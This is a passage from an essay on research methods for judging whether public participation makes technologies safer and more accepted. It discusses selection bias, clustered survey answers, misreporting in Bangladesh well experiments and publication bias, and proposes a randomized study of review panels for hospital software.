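Authorities and companies do not choose at random where to involve the public. A planning office may hold meetings only where it expects strong opposition. Suppose 40% of residents oppose a project in those towns, compared with 20% elsewhere, and the meetings reduce the 40% to 35%. A researcher who compares the towns afterwards will find more opposition where meetings took place, and may conclude that the meetings increased it.

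The opposite effect occurs when conscientious developers are more likely to involve affected people. A company that invites patients to discuss a new device may also test it for longer, and researchers will then attribute to the meetings some of the reduction in injuries that came from the testing. They can adjust for differences they have measured, such as the testing budget, but conscientiousness is hard to measure. Tompsett (2014), in *Essays on Infrastructure and Development*, attributes the shortage of unbiased evidence on infrastructure to the same problem, since places that get infrastructure differ from places that do not.

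In the Bangladesh water experiment, the estimated effect depended on whether the researchers accounted for conditions before the programme began. Madajewicz and colleagues had planned to choose at random which villages would get the programme, but in Matlab the project director included every village in one area, and those villages had less safe water to begin with. Across the whole sample, the researchers found no statistically significant effect when they compared villages only at the end, but a gain of about 15 percentage points when they compared each village with its own starting point. The departure from the plan did not affect the comparison between ways of choosing sites, which the researchers had assigned at random as planned.

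Random assignment is therefore the best remedy, and measuring everything before the process starts is the next best. Randomized experiments are rare. The National Academies explain that it is hard to assemble enough participatory processes for a statistical comparison, even when researchers vary only one thing. The Bangladesh researchers managed it because wells are small and cheap, whereas facilities such as nuclear waste stores are too large and expensive to build in the numbers an experiment would need.

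### Who comes

A participation process includes only people whom the organisers reach and who are willing to come. Most of the 37 AI projects that Kim and colleagues examined found participants through organisations, or through social media, websites, advertisements and formal events. People who belong to no organisation and distrust the company will seldom appear in such samples. Kim and colleagues also cite interviews by Kallina and Singh in which 70% of practitioners said their samples were not inclusive enough. Some groups were hard to identify or contact, and had little incentive to join.

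They acknowledge a similar limitation in their own study. They approached ten researchers they already knew of and interviewed five, so personal networks influenced whose experience they heard about.

The direction of the bias depends on what researchers measure and who takes part. Studies of acceptance will usually overstate it if satisfied people volunteer, and understate it if most participants belong to a group campaigning against the technology. Studies of detection probably understate what affected people could contribute, because the people most at risk often have the least time to take part. But volunteers may be unusually observant, in which case a second panel would detect fewer harms than the first.

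Many of the projects left out details of how they recruited people, so readers often cannot tell which bias to expect. At a minimum, organisers should report how many people they invited, how many refused and why. They could also phone some of those who refused, ask each to name one harm, and check whether their answers differ from the panel's.

For acceptance, researchers can remove the bias by inviting people at random and comparing everyone they invited with everyone they did not. Suppose 20% of those invited attend a meeting, and the meeting changes nobody's mind. Of the attendees, 80% accept the project because they liked it already, compared with 40% of those who stayed at home. Comparing attendees with absentees suggests that the meeting raised acceptance by 40 percentage points. But average acceptance among everyone invited is

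0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%,

which is also what the researchers would find among people they had not invited. If the meeting had persuaded an extra 10% of the attendees, the invited group's average would be 50%. Dividing the two-point difference by the 20% who attended recovers the true effect of ten points. The drawback is that a two-point difference takes a large survey to detect.

### How 150 answers can be worth 38

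Researchers usually ask participants afterwards how the process went. The National Academies warn of halo effects, in which a person's judgement of one thing affects their judgement of others. A delegate who enjoyed the meetings may also rate the science, the cost and the final decision highly. Halo effects make these benefits seem more closely linked than they are, and can make a pleasant process seem to have produced results it did not. For instance, participants in the EPA's negotiated rule-making thought their rules were better able to survive a legal challenge, but opponents sued over them about as often as over other rules.

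Researchers can reduce the problem by asking half of the participants about the process and the other half about the decision. That does not help if the whole group shares an overly favorable view, so researchers also need evidence from outside the group, such as court records or an inspection.

A shared view causes a further problem, because people in the same process do not give independent answers. They sat through the same meetings with the same chair and received the same decision. Let ρ be the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between processes. If N people took part in processes with an average of k members each, their answers contain about as much information as

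N ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent answers.

Take 150 respondents from 14 processes, close to the numbers in the rule-making comparison. There are about 10.7 people per process. If 30% of the variation comes from differences between processes, the 150 answers are worth

150 ÷ (1 + 9.7 × 0.3) ≈ 38.

If everyone in a process gave the same rating, they would be worth only 14.

Suppose half of the 150 respondents took part in seven negotiations and the other half in seven ordinary procedures. The negotiators are one point more satisfied on average, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of two points. A researcher who treats all 150 people as independent will calculate that a gap this large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. After allowing for the grouping of respondents into 14 processes, the figure is about 15%. The estimated difference is still one point, but the evidence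 for it is weak.

Some analyses correct for this, including Langbein's of the EPA rules, though the usual corrections are unreliable with only 14 groups. Madajewicz and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging the interviews in each village, usually 40, and comparing villages instead of households. That left 107 villages in the main comparison of the three approaches. The advantage of the rules on participation was significant at the conventional 5% level against the two other approaches combined, but only at the 10% level against each one separately. Treating the households as independent would have made the result look far more certain.

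### Changing what people say

Taking part can change people's survey answers as well as their behaviour. Suppose the use of safe water rises by 10 percentage points in every village, however it chose its wells. In villages where residents helped choose the site, another 10% say they use the well when they don't, because they feel they ought to. Participation would then appear to have doubled the benefit.

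This objection applied to the Bangladesh experiment, which mainly measured what households said about their water. Two of the researchers obtained a grant to investigate. ISERP's *Doctoral Dissertation Research in DRMS* describes their plan to watch who used the wells and compare the counts with the survey answers. Because the villages had been randomly assigned to different ways of deciding, the researchers could also test whether participation caused people to exaggerate.

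In villages where a new well had been installed and still worked, the researchers observed 20 households per village using it, while the survey had implied 52, according to the project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. Preliminary checks ruled out some simple explanations for the gap, such as a change in use over time or people who fetched water only occasionally. The researchers were still verifying whether participation affected the exaggeration; according to the summary, it "may induce differences in reporting behavior". They do not seem to have published a final result.

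If people exaggerated by the same proportion everywhere, the rules would still have helped more than the alternatives, but the programme would have reached fewer people than the survey suggests. If people exaggerated more where they had helped to decide, the rules' advantage would be smaller.

Habib and colleagues reply that the advantage of the rules became slightly larger when they used the interviewers' own inspection of a water source wherever one was available. But an inspection can only show whether the source a household named is safe, not whether the household uses it. They also say that tests in a similar setting found very little reporting bias. That is reassuring about surveys of this kind in general, but it doesn't explain the gap between 20 and 52.

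In a later trial in a similar setting, Cocciolo and colleagues tested the water of 6,051 households for arsenic and faecal bacteria. Each new well led about ten households to switch to arsenic-free sources, but the water stored at home improved for only an estimated five households per well, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers think some arsenic may already have been settling out during storage, so switching made less difference to what people drank. All the villages that received wells used the same participatory process to choose the sites, so the trial cannot show whether taking part changes what people report.

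The tests also detected faecal bacteria in a third of the new wells, and the programme did not reduce people's exposure to these bacteria. A survey about arsenic would have missed this. Researchers who measure only the harm that a project was meant to prevent can overlook another that it leaves in place or creates.

People may also misreport how a decision was made. In villages that could decide however they liked, 63% of survey respondents said that the village had decided in a big meeting. Focus groups gave the same answer at first, but when the interviewer asked who had actually made the decision, every group said that a few influential people had decided alone. A study that relied on the survey would have classed many of these villages as participatory and understated the difference that real participation makes. Observers at the meetings, or a follow-up question in the survey, would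 have reduced the error.

Praise for a process is hardest to interpret, because people give up nothing by offering it and may do so to please the organisers. Cocciolo, Habib and Tompsett (2019), in *Understanding institutional persistence*, therefore asked households in Bangladesh to choose between ways of making a decision that might really affect them. On average, households would give up about $9 of subsidy for their village's well to have a consensus meeting with rules instead of their community's usual way of deciding. That is about 2.6 times a labourer's daily wage, though the whole village would have to make up the money. Some households learned only after answering that the choice had real consequences. Those who knew beforehand were slightly less keen on the methods associated with the organisation running the project, so politeness had inflated the answers, but apparently not by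 much.

### What gets published, and what it counts as participation

Researchers who study participation tend to believe in it, and the National Academies acknowledge that this may bias the literature. Enthusiasts may be more likely to do the research, and reviewers who share their views may be harder on unfavourable findings. The literature could be considerably biased even though it includes many disappointing results, which the Academies find somewhat reassuring. For example, a method that makes no difference on average might receive 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable evaluations by chance. If journals published all the favourable ones and 10 of the others, 75% of the published evaluations would be favourable.

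Better evidence comes from researchers who were not looking for an effect of participation. Mitchell and colleagues, whose work the Academies summarise, studied why some scientific assessments of global problems, such as climate change and ozone loss, influenced policymakers more than others. They rarely cited research on public participation, but they found that assessments involving more stakeholders were perceived as more influential. Enthusiasm for participation is unlikely to explain this result, although greater influence on policymakers does not necessarily mean fewer injuries.

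Registering a study in advance deals with part of the problem, because others can then see which studies never reported a result. Cocciolo, Habib and Tompsett went further with their second question, whether experience of consensus meetings changes people's preferences. They published their hypotheses and methods after collecting the data but before comparing the villages that had held such meetings with those that had not, so they could no longer choose whichever test gave the most attractive result.

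Even a complete set of studies would be hard to combine, because "participation" can mean an evening meeting or two years of negotiation. The Academies separate four dimensions of participation: how many kinds of people take part, how early and how often they do so, how intensively they take part, and how much influence they have. Published studies do not always distinguish these dimensions.

Combining different features of participation into one measure can hide effects that point in different directions. William Leach reviewed 25 studies of participation in the work of the US Forest Service. Twelve identified a thorough and sustained process as a key to success, and none found that it did harm. Broad participation was a key to success in ten studies but a hindrance in six. A single average for "participation" would understate the value of a thorough and sustained process and hide the disagreement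 about broad participation.

Studies can solve this by recording each dimension and varying one at a time. Even the Bangladesh experiment did this only partly. Its most successful approach combined several rules, so nobody can tell which of them was responsible for its success.

### Acceptance on the day

Most studies of acceptance rely on a single questionnaire, given before anything is built, so they can overestimate or underestimate how well people will accept the technology once it is in use. Someone who dreads the noise of a wind farm may hardly notice it once the turbines are running, while a neighbour who approved of the drawings may find that the blades cast a flickering shadow across the kitchen.

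The later Bangladesh trial shows that communities can approve a technology and still make limited use of it. Communities had to agree unanimously on where to put each well, at meetings that about half of the households attended. About two-fifths of the people at the meetings were women. A questionnaire at the end of these meetings would presumably have recorded wide acceptance. But households whose water had contained arsenic, and who lived closest to a new well, collected only about 40% of their drinking and cooking water from it. Most of those who did not use it said that women were uncomfortable fetching water outside the family compound and that the well was too far away, even when it was less than a minute's walk.

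Researchers should therefore return to the same people after the technology has been in use for a while, and record what they do as well as what they say. Useful signs include complaints, lawsuits, refusals to use the technology, and ways people avoid it. The earlier experiment measured water use up to about two years after the wells were installed, a much longer follow-up than in most studies of acceptance.

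### A study that would measure the effects

A single study could avoid most of these problems by using a technology that developers release often and in many versions. Hospital software is a good candidate. It is used to schedule nurses, select which patients get a reminder and order what a doctor sees, and its faults often hurt somebody within months. The design below uses invented numbers and assumes that several suppliers agree to include 600 planned changes to such software in the study.

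Before the developers settle the details of a change, the researchers assign it at random to one of three kinds of review:

- developers from another team
- specialists in patient safety and in how people use software
- affected people, such as nurses, patients and carers, invited at random and paid

Each panel has six members and the same number of hours, so that no panel does better just because it has more people or time. Harms that a review prevents can't be observed directly, so the group reviewed by other developers serves as a comparison. If a kind of injury occurs in that group but rarely in the others, the outside reviews probably prevented it.

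Panel members first write their own lists without talking to each other, so that the researchers can make a capture–recapture estimate. The panel then agrees on its ten most important warnings, a limit that prevents it from seeming to have foreseen a harm only because it listed everything. For each warning, it states who would be hurt, how, and how likely this is within a year if nobody changes the design. The researchers register the warnings before release. The panel then meets the developers, who decide what to change and record their reasons.

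Developers should fix any serious danger at once. For minor ones, such as a confusing screen, they could introduce the fix in a randomly chosen half of the hospitals first. Comparing the two halves would directly measure the harm that the fix prevented. If a change is withheld on a panel's advice, the researchers must still include it in the analysis and count both the good and the harm it would have done. Otherwise, the most worried panels would distort the results.

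After release, the researchers check a random sample of hospital records and interview staff at fixed times instead of relying on complaints, since people who have reviewed the software may have learned to complain. Assessors decide, without knowing who reviewed a change, whether it caused an injury, how serious the injury was, and whether the injury matches a registered warning.

To measure acceptance, the researchers survey nurses and patients who took no part in the review, before release and again after six and twelve months. They tell half of these people, chosen at random, who reviewed the software. They also record how often staff refuse to use a feature or work around it. Throughout, they analyse results by software change instead of by person, and publish them whatever they are.

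Suppose a change reviewed only by developers causes ten incidents in its first year on average, with a standard deviation of six between changes. With 200 changes in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in incidents of about 17%. It would almost certainly miss a reduction of three percentage points, like the one in the earlier invented example. Detecting that reduction would require more than 6,000 changes per group. The first two links are easier to measure, because each change produces ten warnings and a record of what the developers did about them.

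| Result | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| Affected people's warnings match more of the serious incidents than specialists' warnings do | Affected people know about harms that other outsiders miss |
| Specialists and affected people do equally well, and better than other developers | Outside review helps, but it need not involve affected people |
| Affected people give more correct warnings, but developers change no more than in the other groups | Uptake is the obstacle, and panels may need more power |
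| Developers make more changes, but incidents do not fall | The changes fail, deal with minor harms or create new ones |
| Incidents fall, but non-participants are no more accepting | Participation makes the technology safer without winning people over |
| Non-participants are more accepting only if told about the panel, and incidents do not fall | Participation reassures people without protecting them |
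| No group differs from another on any measure | Any benefit in software of this kind is too small for the study to detect |

A warning that developers acted on should not match any later incident, because the fix should have prevented the harm. The fairest way to compare warnings with incidents is therefore to use the warnings that developers rejected, along with the minor ones whose fixes reached only half of the hospitals. If developers reject mainly the weakest warnings, this test will understate every panel's accuracy, especially that of the panel they listened to most.
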